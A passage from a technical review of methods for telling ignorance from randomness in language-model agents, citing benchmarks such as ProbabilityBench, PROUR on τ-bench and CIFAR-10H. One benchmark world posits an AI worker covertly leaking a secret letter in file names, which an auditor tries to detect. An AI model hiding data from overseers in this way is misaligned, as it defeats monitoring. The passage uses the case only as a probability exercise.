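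$$\text{Var}_\theta\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \approx \big\| \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta) \big\|^2 .$$

For example, a model with two weights might have sensitivities of 3 and 4, which gives an estimate of $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. If each weight is independently uncertain by 0.01, the variance of the prediction is $25 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0025$, so a forecast of 20% would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The formula assumes that all weights are equally and independently uncertain, and that the uncertainty is small. It also leaves out the variance of each weight ($0.01^2$ in this example), which nobody knows for a real language model. The estimates can therefore rank predictions, but they can't show what share of the total variance is epistemic.

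The epistemic estimate also depends heavily on how confident the forecast is. For a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, the estimate contains a factor of $(p(1-p))^2$, which is 0.0256 for a 20% forecast but only about 0.0001 for a 1% forecast. If the score behind the probability is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, the 1% forecast will get an epistemic estimate about 260 times smaller and so appear better informed. A model that is confidently wrong would therefore tend to get a low epistemic estimate.

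Grünefeld and colleagues tracked this estimate and two aleatoric ones as five small models worked through problems step by step. Simple classifiers could use these estimates to predict whether the final answer would be right. On school mathematics problems, a logistic regression scored between 0.73 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but on a set of logic puzzles it was close to chance for two of the five models. The epistemic estimate alone did slightly worse than the aleatoric ones. That isn't surprising, because each problem has exactly one correct answer, and Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy tracks ignorance under those conditions, whatever label it is given. The experiments show that uncertainty helps to predict mistakes, but they don't test whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

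In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) defend the second reading but change how to measure it. They argue that the answers aren't needed to detect ambiguity and can distort the result. If each interpretation leads to one answer and no two share an answer, the mutual information equals the entropy of the interpretations, so generating the answers only adds computation.

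When those conditions fail, the model's ignorance can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the language model has no information about either customer database and forecasts a 20% chance of failure for both. The mutual information is then zero even though the request is ambiguous. Now suppose the request is clear, but the model forecasts a 10% chance of failure when the clarification mentions "the live customer database" and 30% when it mentions "the customer database in production". If the two phrases mean the same thing and are equally common, the method reports 0.047 bits of ambiguity when there is none.

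Nahum and colleagues therefore ask a language model for possible interpretations, group those that mean the same thing and compute the entropy of the groups. The model can also estimate how likely each interpretation is. On three benchmarks, covering questions about facts, questions about images and requests for database queries, the best version detected ambiguous inputs with an average score of 63.3, against 60.9 for the best method that used answers. Chance is 50, so neither is very good. The gain in efficiency was clearer, as the new method needed between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much output text. Its estimates were also less correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

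The method assumes that the language model can list the plausible interpretations, which requires knowledge. If the model has never seen the company's list of databases, it may fail to list both of the ones that fit. The method also measures uncertainty about what the user means rather than about the outcome. In the example with two customer databases, the interpretations have an entropy of 0.722 bits, but learning which one the user means removes only 0.348 bits of uncertainty about whether the script will fail. An agent that only has to forecast the outcome needs the 0.348-bit figure. An agent that has to run the migration also needs to know which database to change, even if the script is equally likely to work on both.

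### Undefined, unidentifiable or hard to estimate

Critics of the split make three complaints, which have different remedies. One is that the two parts are undefined. This is true until someone specifies what may vary, as the swapped labels show. A designer can easily fix this by naming each unknown, such as the database setting, the user's intention or the model's weights, and reporting a separate number for each.

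Another complaint is that even when the parts are clearly defined, they can't be worked out from the output. In Case B, once the setting is named as the unknown, there is a definite answer to how much uncertainty learning it would remove, but no formula or larger sample can recover that answer from the 20%. The agent needs other evidence, such as forecasts from several models or repeated outcomes for the same situation.

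The parts are also hard to estimate. Nobody can compute the exact probability of every possible set of weights for a large language model, so researchers use adapters, gradients and other approximations. More computing power and better methods can improve these estimates, but even a perfect distribution over weights would leave out uncertainty about an unread setting on a particular database.

Cases A and B still differ despite all three complaints, because reading the setting helps in one and not in the other, whatever the language model outputs. An agent that suspects a particular setting matters can apply the clarification method to it directly, by asking the model for one forecast with the setting on and another with it off. If the forecasts are close to 0% and 100%, the setting is worth reading. If both are 20%, either the setting doesn't matter or the forecasts don't reflect its effect.

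## What extra evidence lets ignorance be told from randomness?

Repeated runs of the script can distinguish Case A from Case B, even though the forecast is 20% in both. Suppose the agent copies the database to a sandbox (an isolated test system), runs the migration there, restores the copy to its starting state and runs the migration again. In Case A each run has its own 20% chance of a timeout, so both fail with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the results differ with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. In Case B the setting decides both runs, so both fail with probability 0.2 and the results never differ. The middle row of the table is the earlier example in which the script fails 5% of the time under the right setting and 80% under the wrong one.

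| | Both fail | Results differ | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 5% (weight 0.8) or 80% (weight 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Case B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

Let $R$ be this database's failure chance, which the agent doesn't know, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If the two runs are independent for any given $R$, the probability that both fail is the average of $R^2$. The covariance of the two outcomes is then

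$$\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1]\,\mathbb{E}[Y_2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = \text{Var}(R) .$$

The epistemic part of the variance is 0 in Case A, 0.09 in the middle row and 0.16 in Case B. The aleatoric part is the average of $R(1-R)$, which equals half the probability that the results differ. It is 0.16, 0.07 and 0 in the same three cases. An engineer can estimate both parts by counting, without listing any candidate models.

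Running the action twice on each database provides the extra evidence. One run per database isn't enough, however many databases are tested, because the probability that a single run fails is the average of $R$, which is 20% in all three situations. Two runs per database distinguish the situations quickly. In Case A, for example, both runs would have the same outcome on every one of ten databases only about 2% of the time.

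### What has to stay the same between the runs

The sandbox has to restore the same hidden facts for each run but let random events differ between runs. If each restored copy had a newly chosen setting, the two runs in Case B would be independent, and the agent would mistake its ignorance for randomness. If the sandbox replayed a recording of the network, both runs in Case A would have the same timeouts, so randomness would look like ignorance.

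Some facts can reasonably count as either unknown or random, and a designer decides which by choosing what stays fixed between runs. In the version of Case A where network load predicts timeouts, two runs in the same minute share the load, and their covariance is 0.0675. Two runs on different days have independent loads and a covariance of zero. Both figures are correct. Comparing runs in the same minute treats the load as something the agent doesn't know about the run, while comparing runs on different days treats it as part of the noise.

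An agent with a faithful sandbox may not need the covariance for its current database, since in Case B a single rehearsal shows whether the script works. Repeated runs are more useful as training data. Maintainers could rehearse each of several thousand old migrations twice and train a predictor on the results. The predictor could then estimate both parts for a new database that nobody can copy.

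### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, developed a training method of this kind. Their model predicts one outcome, then sees it and predicts a second, independent outcome for the same situation. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking helps only a student who doesn't already know the material, so the amount by which the second prediction changes measures ignorance. For an outcome $y$, the estimated variance of its unknown probability is

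$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\big] ,$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of seeing $y$ again after seeing it once. In Case A a failure leaves the forecast at 20%, so $V = 0$. In Case B it raises the forecast to 100%, so $V = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. In the middle row it raises it to 65%, and $V = 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.09$. Training requires pairs, but afterwards the model can score a new situation with no real outcome at all, by treating its own guess as the one it saw.

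Johnson and colleagues prove that this variance is right if the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs occur as often as the model predicts among the situations it treats alike. They assume nothing about how the world generates outcomes. The result also bounds the error. The true probability lies within $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ of the forecast in at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of such situations. If $V$ is 0.0005, at least 95% of the databases with a 20% forecast have a true failure chance between 10% and 30%. In Case B the bound is wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%, so the forecast could be completely wrong for this database.

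Pairs can also expose a poor forecaster, whether or not it was trained on them. For a forecast $\hat p$, the average of $(Y_1 - \hat p)(Y_2 - \hat p)$ equals the average squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. With a forecast of 20%, two failures contribute 0.64, two successes 0.04 and a mixed pair −0.16. Weighted by the table's probabilities, these sum to 0 in Case A and 0.16 in Case B. For problems with two outcomes, Johnson and colleagues compute this product on a separate set of pairs and use it to widen a miscalibrated model's error bounds until they hold.

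They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what fraction of people would choose each label, and each training pair consisted of two people's labels for one photograph. The best pair-trained model estimated its own average squared error at 0.054, against an actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks used the disagreement among its networks to estimate an error of 0.014, when its actual error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding categories. The ensemble's error nearly tripled to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153, against an actual 0.150.

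For text, the researchers trained a small language model on statements about the digits of pi. Early digits came up often and later ones rarely, and many different statements are true of the same digit ("it is spelled with five letters", "that's an odd number"), so a low probability could mean either ignorance or variety. They measured confidence with the ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$, the probability of a statement divided by its probability after the model has been shown the same statement. For a digit the model hadn't learned, being shown the statement that it is spelled "seven" made that statement about ten times as likely, which gave a confidence of 0.09. In theory, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on how often such statements are false, and the limit mostly held. But the ratio should never exceed 1, and it reached 10,000 or more for a few garbled statements because the model's forecasts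 for unusual pairs were badly calibrated.

The experiment closest to an agent's situation used Frozen Lake, a simple navigation game in which a shortcut across a lake saves time, but one patch of ice, in a different place each episode, is unsafe. The model learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the patch was, while the model could see it only half the time. If one expert crosses at a certain place, that place must be safe, so the model gives a higher probability to a second expert crossing there too. This increase shows that the model lacks information the experts have. When the researchers rejected every route whose ratio was more than 0.05 away from 1, the model crossed the lake if it could see the patch and walked around the lake if it couldn't. The training data included no accidents, but the method did need demonstrations from experts who knew where the patch was.

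### More than two runs

Two runs are enough to split the variance, but not always the entropy. Suppose the script never fails under one setting and fails 65% of the time under another, and the second setting has a probability of about 31%. Two runs then both fail with probability 0.13 and differ with probability 0.14, the same as in the middle row of the table. But the average entropy of the two possibilities is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.37 for that row. A third run would help to tell this belief from the one in the table, since three failures in a row have a probability of 8.4% under this belief and 10.3% under the table's.

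*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the work on pairs to any number $k$ of repeated outcomes. The predictor gives a distribution over possible probabilities, such as "an 80% chance that the failure rate is 0% and a 20% chance that it is 100%". It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities have that distribution among the situations that get the same prediction. The aleatoric estimate then equals the average true randomness in that group, and the epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from the group's overall forecast. Like the result for pairs, this guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the data or on the right type of model.

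The method Ahdritz and colleagues propose requires several independent outcomes for each situation. In their example, a model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. If all such X-rays are truly ambiguous, two doctors will disagree half the time. If half the X-rays clearly show a break that needs a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree. With only one opinion per X-ray, these two cases would look the same. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient's health, occur only once.

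The guarantee also applies to averages. Suppose a predictor gives 20% to a large group of databases, half of them like Case A and half like Case B. Its aleatoric estimate, measured as variance, should be 0.08, which is the correct average even though each database's own variance is either 0.16 or 0. An agent that can't tell the databases apart can't do better, but it shouldn't treat 0.08 as the variance for the database it is about to migrate.

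An engineer can add the method to an existing forecaster by grouping past situations by their forecast, observing $k$ outcomes for each situation, and using the observed fractions as the group's distribution of probabilities. Treating fractions as probabilities adds an error that, in the worst case, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With two possible outcomes and 100 runs per database, this error is at most 5 percentage points on average. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two runs are enough to estimate variance if one uses them to estimate the average of $R^2$, as in the covariance calculation.

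They tried this on CIFAR-10H with up to 50 labels per photograph. The estimate of how much people disagree became more accurate as $k$ grew, and was clearly better with more than two labels than with two. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed ordinary objects, closely cropped or at odd angles, that people recognise easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

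### Showing a model its own answer

Developers of language models seldom have independent pairs to train on, but they can still show a model an answer and see whether its forecast changes. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) do this with an in-context learning test in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The model first proposes several next tokens for a prompt. For each proposal, the researchers build a new prompt that contains the original prompt, followed by the proposed token and the original prompt again. They expect a model that lacks a fact to treat the proposal as new information and repeat it, and a model that faces several natural continuations to be less affected. The score is the lowest entropy among the new forecasts, and a low score suggests ignorance. The test did better than chance.

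As with two runs of a script, separate answers to a question should be independent for anyone who knows the true distribution, so an earlier answer should help predict the next one only for someone who doesn't know it.

But an ordinary language model learns from documents, where successive answers aren't independent. A web page that has just listed heat as one part of the fire triangle will probably list fuel or oxygen next, so a model that has learned all three may become less likely to give "heat" as its next answer. Other documents are repetitive, so a model could learn from them to copy an answer it had already learned was one of several. Training on pairs of independent answers avoids both problems. The proposed answer is also only the model's guess, so a large shift suggests that an outside fact would change the forecast but doesn't provide that fact.

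### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

To check their test, Ahdritz and colleagues needed to know which of a model's uncertainties came from ignorance. Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in ordinary text, so they used a much larger model's predictions as a stand-in. If a small model's prediction is uncertain after "Vänern is the largest lake in" and the large model's isn't, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, or due to ignorance. If both predictions are uncertain after "Vänern is", they count the small model's uncertainty as roughly aleatoric, or due to randomness.

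They then trained small probes on the activations of a model with 7 billion parameters to predict where a model with 65 billion would be confident. The probes scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code, so they probably weren't just detecting words that tend to precede a fact. The researchers compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, so the probes couldn't rely on entropy alone. They began with an easier task that left out borderline tokens.

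Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge, which this method labels as randomness. For an agent, the most important gaps may be ones that no model of any size can fill. In Case B, neither model has been given the setting on this particular database, so both would forecast 20% and the label would be "aleatoric". Comparing the two models can reveal only ignorance that more training would reduce, so it misses facts the agent could find out by looking.

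### Disagreement between separately trained models

Comparing models of similar size can also help tell ignorance from randomness. A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time can seem certain when it is sampled repeatedly. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore compares how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers, and treats the gap as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three models each repeat a single answer, and two predict that a script will work while the third predicts that it will fail. Similarity within each model is 1, but only one of the three pairs of models agrees, so the average similarity between models is a third and the gap is two thirds.

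Adding this gap to the usual measure of inconsistency predicted mistakes better and improved decisions about when to abstain. It detected confident mistakes best on tasks with nearly unique correct answers. That fits the results of Tomov and colleagues, whose ensemble of three models did well on questions with one correct answer but no better than chance on their most ambiguous set. In Case B, however, three models that had learned the same statistics would each predict "fail" a fifth of the time. Their answers would be as similar between models as within each model, so the gap would be zero.

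### How much of its ignorance an ensemble can detect

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of language models' missing knowledge shows up as disagreement. Let $\bar L$ be the average logarithmic loss of an ensemble's members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined forecast, and $E$ the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor with the same text to read. Then

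$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E) .$$

The left side is the reducible loss. The researchers call the first part on the right *visible* because it depends on how much the members' forecasts differ, and the second part *invisible* because it consists of errors the members share.

For example, if the prompt states a setting under which the script always works, then $E = 0$. Suppose two models nevertheless forecast a 10% and a 30% chance of failure, for an average loss of 0.333 bits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly combine forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling, which here gives an 18% chance of failure and a loss of 0.285 bits. The models' disagreement therefore reveals only 0.049 bits, about 15% of the reducible loss. It would reveal none if both models had forecast 20%.

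The perfect predictor in this definition is given the same text as the models. If that text leaves out the setting in Case B, the 0.722 bits belong to $E$ and to neither part. If the text includes the setting but no model has learned what it does, the bits belong to the invisible part. An ensemble detects them only if its members have learned different things about the setting.

Disagreement shrinks as models grow, but shared errors shrink faster. In one family of public models, a tenfold increase in size would reduce disagreement by about 31% and shared errors by about 42%, according to the fitted curves. The other families showed the same pattern, so ensembles of larger models should detect a larger share of their ignorance. This is compatible with the finding by Christensen and colleagues that disagreement makes up a smaller share of total entropy in larger image classifiers, because total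 entropy also includes randomness. Nobody knows $E$ for real text, so the exact share of ignorance detected is uncertain, and it could grow only slightly if $E$ is low enough.

The same work measures how much disagreement an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training to save compute. Models that shared the first half of their training, then continued separately on the same data in different orders, disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. Models that separated with only a tenth of the training left disagreed about 82% less. Adapters trained on a shared model a little over 60% of the way through its training disagreed between a quarter and half as much as full copies that separated at the same point. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a reward for disagreement during training, the members disagreed more but also became less accurate, which mostly cancelled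 the benefit.

For large enough models, disagreement was better than either entropy or a probe like the ones Ahdritz and colleagues trained at identifying where a model was furthest from a more capable reference model. But like any comparison that treats a larger model as the truth, this one misses ignorance that the reference model shares.

### Tests with exact probabilities

All these methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew the true probability in each case. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented three small worlds and wrote down all their rules, so that the true probabilities could be known. In each world, hidden facts determine a yes-or-no outcome, and a memo reveals some of those facts in plain English. The researchers can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given a memo by summing over all the hidden states that could have produced that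 memo.

In one world, an AI worker may be leaking a secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in a file name that otherwise consists of random letters. It does so half the time. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret letter is one of eight, and finds one of those eight at that position. A leak would always produce such a match, and chance would produce one in 8 cases out of 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

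$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 76\% .$$

The other worlds concern whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts.

Hidden facts determine every outcome, so what counts as randomness depends on what the memo includes. In the credit world, the average entropy is 0.132 bits with a full memo, 0.305 bits when the memo omits the company's cash buffer, and 0.538 bits when it also omits the company's upcoming debt repayments.

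Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability instead of text. Each model was given 25 memos with their outcomes before judging new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities were closest to the truth for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were closest in the other two worlds. Decision models mostly offered the best accuracy for their price.

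More examples didn't always improve the forecasts. In the peer-review world, as the number of examples rose from none to 50, the average divergence from the true probabilities fell from 0.36 to 0.29 bits for Jev, a decision model, but rose from 0.29 to 0.59 bits for GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model. With 50 examples, Luna did slightly worse than a forecaster that ignored the memo and always gave the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would have had a divergence of about 0.52 bits. An agent's forecast can thus be a poor guide to the true probabilities, even before anyone tries to separate ignorance from randomness in it.

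The benchmark also follows up on higher-order calibration. Dai and colleagues drew between 1 and 50 outcomes per memo, grouped the memos by a simple model's forecast, and used the observed fractions as each group's distribution of probabilities. With two outcomes per memo in the credit world, this distribution was close to the one that pairs should produce, with an average distance of 0.017, but its distance from the distribution of true probabilities was 0.144. Two outcomes can give only 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a group in which every company had exactly a 50% risk would seem to contain some safe companies and some doomed ones. The gap narrowed with more outcomes. Raw fractions can therefore mislead when read as probabilities, but this problem doesn't affect the covariance, which allows for the noise in each pair.

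### Why the answers of one model aren't repeated outcomes

Many estimators for language models also rely on repetition, but they repeat the model's answer rather than the event. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested what such estimators detect. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third omits a detail needed to answer it. They applied 16 estimators to five models. The table shows average scores for four of the estimators. A score of 1 means that an estimator ranks answers perfectly from best to worst, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Semantic density combines token probabilities with how closely sampled answers agree in meaning.

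| Estimator | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Every estimator got worse when lack of knowledge wasn't the only source of uncertainty. When a question has several correct answers, a well-informed model spreads its probability among them and looks ignorant. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one interpretation and often kept to it, so they looked more certain than when they simply got an answer wrong. Similarly, an agent asked to migrate "the customer database" could choose the same one of the two databases every time and appear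 to have no doubts.

The study covers short factual questions and doesn't include models that reason at length before answering, so newer agents may behave differently. Even so, running a script twice can show whether its results vary, which sampling one model can't do no matter how many times it is repeated, because the samples show only how the model's answers vary.

### Actions that change the situation

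In nearly all of these tests, an answer doesn't change the thing it is about. A photograph stays the same however many people label it, and a company in ProbabilityBench defaults or survives whatever the model predicts. The models also have no way to get the missing cash-buffer figure, so the tests measure the quality of forecasts but not whether an agent would choose a useful check. Frozen Lake does involve actions, but a simulator can restart every episode.

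Many real actions can't be repeated from the same starting point. An agent can restore a database from a copy, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. Engineers can sometimes find two similar cases to compare instead. If ten databases share a configuration that the agent hasn't read, migrating two of them gives two outcomes under the same settings. The comparison is imperfect because other differences between the two databases could change the results, and that variation would look like chance.

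The guarantees hold on average over situations like those that supplied the pairs, so an agent's choices can also undermine them. Johnson and colleagues prove that their error bound still holds if the agent chooses where to act using only the pair model's own predictions. It may not hold if someone selects the situations using other knowledge. Suppose operators start giving the agent only databases on which the script has already failed once, without telling it. A predictor trained on the old pairs would still forecast a 20% failure rate, which would be correct in Case A, but in Case B every run would fail.

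## Do language-model agents respond differently to the two kinds?

Telling ignorance from randomness is useful to an agent only if it then behaves differently. It should look for information when a check could change its decision, and stop looking when no check would help. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately and have more evidence about the first.

### Asking the user or checking the world

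An agent that lacks information also has to know where to get it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to move to a later flight. One agent asks the customer for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looks up the booking and the available flights but never asks what the customer means by "later", and books the wrong flight.

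Their system, PROUR, chooses before each step between acting, asking the user and checking the world. A language model reads the conversation and makes five separate guesses at what the user wants. For each guess, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a database query or a reply. The system pools these proposals, and the model scores every action under every guess. This gives a distribution $p_k$ over next actions for each guess $k$, and an average distribution $\bar p$. PROUR then splits the entropy of the next action:

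$$H(\bar p) = \Big[H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k) .$$

The part in brackets measures how much the next action depends on what the user wants. If it is above a threshold, the system asks the user. Otherwise, if the average entropy is above a second threshold, the system checks the world using read-only tools, the company's policy or a calculation. If both parts are low, the agent acts.

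Suppose a user asks for a migration of "the customer database", and four of the five guesses lead to one database while the fifth leads to another. If the model gives a single action 100% probability under each guess, the part in brackets is 0.722 bits and the average entropy is zero, so the system asks the user. If the request is clear but the model gives an 80% probability to running the script and 20% to reading a setting first, the part in brackets is zero and the average entropy is 0.722 bits, so the system checks.

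Li and colleagues call the part in brackets aleatoric and the average entropy epistemic, swapping the labels as input clarification ensembling does. They say they use the labels only to show where the missing information is. Their system asks the user first because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user wants.

After PROUR has chosen whom or what to consult, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the question. Li and colleagues trained this model by rewarding questions to the user whose answers made the user's true goal more likely, and checks whose answers made the next action in a reference solution more likely.

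They tested PROUR on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It completed 28.17% of tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. The rates are low partly because the agent ran on a small model. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.12% to 48.20%. Fewer steps don't mean less computing, because each split takes 30 calls to a language model.

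The table shows how success changed when the researchers replaced or removed parts of the system.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| PROUR | 28.17% | 21.33 |
| A prompted model chooses between acting, asking and checking | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| Can ask the user but not check the world | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Can check the world but not ask the user | 22.85% | 30.70 |
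| PROUR without training the question writer | 22.51% | 27.48 |

Training the question writer added 5.7 points, while using the split instead of a prompt added 2.4. With 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, a 2.4-point gap could easily be chance, though PROUR also beat the prompt on a second benchmark, by 29.00% to 26.33%. The split was clearly better at choosing where to look, but better choices evidently don't guarantee many more completed tasks. On 240 airline decisions that the researchers had labelled, the split scored 74% and the prompt 54%, on a measure that weights the three options equally.

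The scores also mean different things for different models. Li and colleagues first set the thresholds for Qwen3-8B, which they used in most of their tests. When they switched to GLM-4-32B and set new thresholds for it, success rose from 33.26% to 37.00%.

The researchers examined 19,022 steps in recorded τ-bench conversations where the agent faced some uncertainty. The uncertainty concerned the world in 89.1% of them and the user's wishes in 10.9%, so an agent that can only ask the user would often ask the wrong source. The proportions probably depend on the setting, since a customer-service agent has a database with most of the relevant facts. They also depend on definitions. Under the rules for labelling the decisions used to set the thresholds, a missing order number or email address counts as a fact about the world, even if the agent has to ask the customer for it.

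PROUR's scores measure doubt about which action to take, not about what the action will cause. If the model strongly favors running the migration script, both scores are close to zero in Cases A and B, and the agent runs the script without reading the setting. The agent would check in Case B only if the model already rated reading the setting as a plausible next step. PROUR also has no category for chance, because once the user's goal is fixed, it treats any remaining doubt as missing evidence. It sorts ignorance by who or what can remove it, which is useful but doesn't separate ignorance from randomness.

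### Stating two numbers instead of one

Asking the agent how uncertain it is takes much less computation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate at every step their confidence that the chosen action would bring them closer to completing the task and their uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the user had specified everything to 1 if critical details were missing. If the uncertainty about the request was 0.5 or more, the prompt required the agent to ask for clarification. This method needs no extra calls to the model and no access to its probabilities.

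Matsnev tested the method on altered versions of two benchmarks, in which half the tasks lacked some detail. In WebShop-Clarification, a set of online shopping tasks, the incomplete requests left out features such as the color. In ALFWorld-Clarification, a set of household tasks in a text game, a goal might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full goal.

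Five language models attempted 100 tasks on each benchmark with each method. The two baseline methods asked the agent for a single confidence score, and one of them also showed the agent its earlier scores. Matsnev measured clarification with F1, which combines precision (the share of tasks where the agent asked that really were incomplete) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks where it asked):

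$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

With two numbers, the average F1 on the household tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.39 and 0.50 for the baselines. On the shopping tasks it was 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21.

These scores are less impressive next to those of an agent that always asks. Half the tasks are incomplete, so that agent would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.67. It would match the average for the household tasks and beat four of the five models on the shopping tasks. F1 also doesn't count correct decisions not to ask. With those included, the models with two numbers were right 68% of the time on the household tasks but only 49% on the shopping tasks, which is about chance.

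The comparison with the baselines doesn't isolate the effect of having two numbers either. Matsnev gave the agents with two numbers a detailed explanation of how to recognise a missing preference, and a rule that made them ask. The baseline agents got only a brief instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A baseline with a single score but the same explanation and rule might have done nearly as well.

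Matsnev found that the average success rate over five benchmarks was lower with two numbers (27.0%) than with the simpler baseline (28.6%). In tasks where only the baseline succeeded, the agent with two numbers often used much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do. The agents' stated confidence was also well above their actual success rate.

Another problem is that combining such scores over a whole task can measure the task's length instead of the agent's confidence. On the standard household tasks, a geometric mean of GPT-5.1's stated confidences predicted failure with a score of 0.90 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the result was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed tasks took more steps, and the formula gave longer tasks a lower mean whatever the agent had said. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*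 similarly found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

Neither number would distinguish Case A from Case B. The method separates doubt about the request from every other kind of doubt. In both cases, the request is equally clear, and a well-calibrated agent would be 80% confident that the script will work.

### Telling the agent what is still unknown

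A separate program can keep track of what the agent doesn't know, so that the agent doesn't have to judge its own ignorance. The belief-based world models of Kumar and colleagues do this, and an agent can query them for how likely each hiding place is.

Simulated futures would be a poor substitute, partly because they may leave out unlikely possibilities. If there is a 5% chance of a hidden danger, a set of 20 simulated futures will omit it 36% of the time.

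Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in three text games, using two common ways of prompting an agent. The games were the household game, one about elementary science experiments in a ten-room house, and one about moving through a grid that the agent can only partly see. Each agent played without help, with access to beliefs, with a tool that checked whether a planned action was valid, and with both.

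Agents that had both beliefs and the validity tool did better than unaided agents in every combination. The benefit was smaller in games a model could already play well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most of the household and science tasks unaided, and beliefs only made it slightly faster. On the grid, beliefs improved its results substantially, but the validity tool made little difference.

The researchers also tested which part of the beliefs mattered. One version kept a record of everything the agent had seen but reported unseen objects only as not yet observed. It did consistently worse than full beliefs. In another test, some hiding places were much more likely than others. Agents given the probabilities found the objects sooner than agents given only a list of possible places, but completed about as many tasks.

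Some of the benefit came from inside knowledge of the games. In one household task, an egg was in the garbage can. With only the validity tool, Claude ran out of moves after searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With beliefs, it received a list of places where the game can put an egg and searched them until it found the egg. The version with memory alone also lacked this knowledge, so a fairer comparison would have given it the same list.

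In the household and science games, the agent is uncertain only about where objects are, and it can always find out by looking. The agents therefore never had to recognise that looking was pointless. Even giving an agent a good source of information may not be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite Qian and others (2026), who gave agents a perfect simulator and found that they often failed to use it when it would have helped.

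### Recognising when no check will help

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 language models on questions that nobody could reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web for information available up to the day of the forecast, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. All 40 cases came from after the models' training data ended, and prices rose in half of them.

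Aggarwal counted an answer as a commitment if it gave a probability. The commitment rate was 6.5% when the prompt contained only the question, 14.8% when it also included two past prices, and 54.0% when it included a full panel of market indicators. When the panel was for a different asset, the rate was 3.5%.

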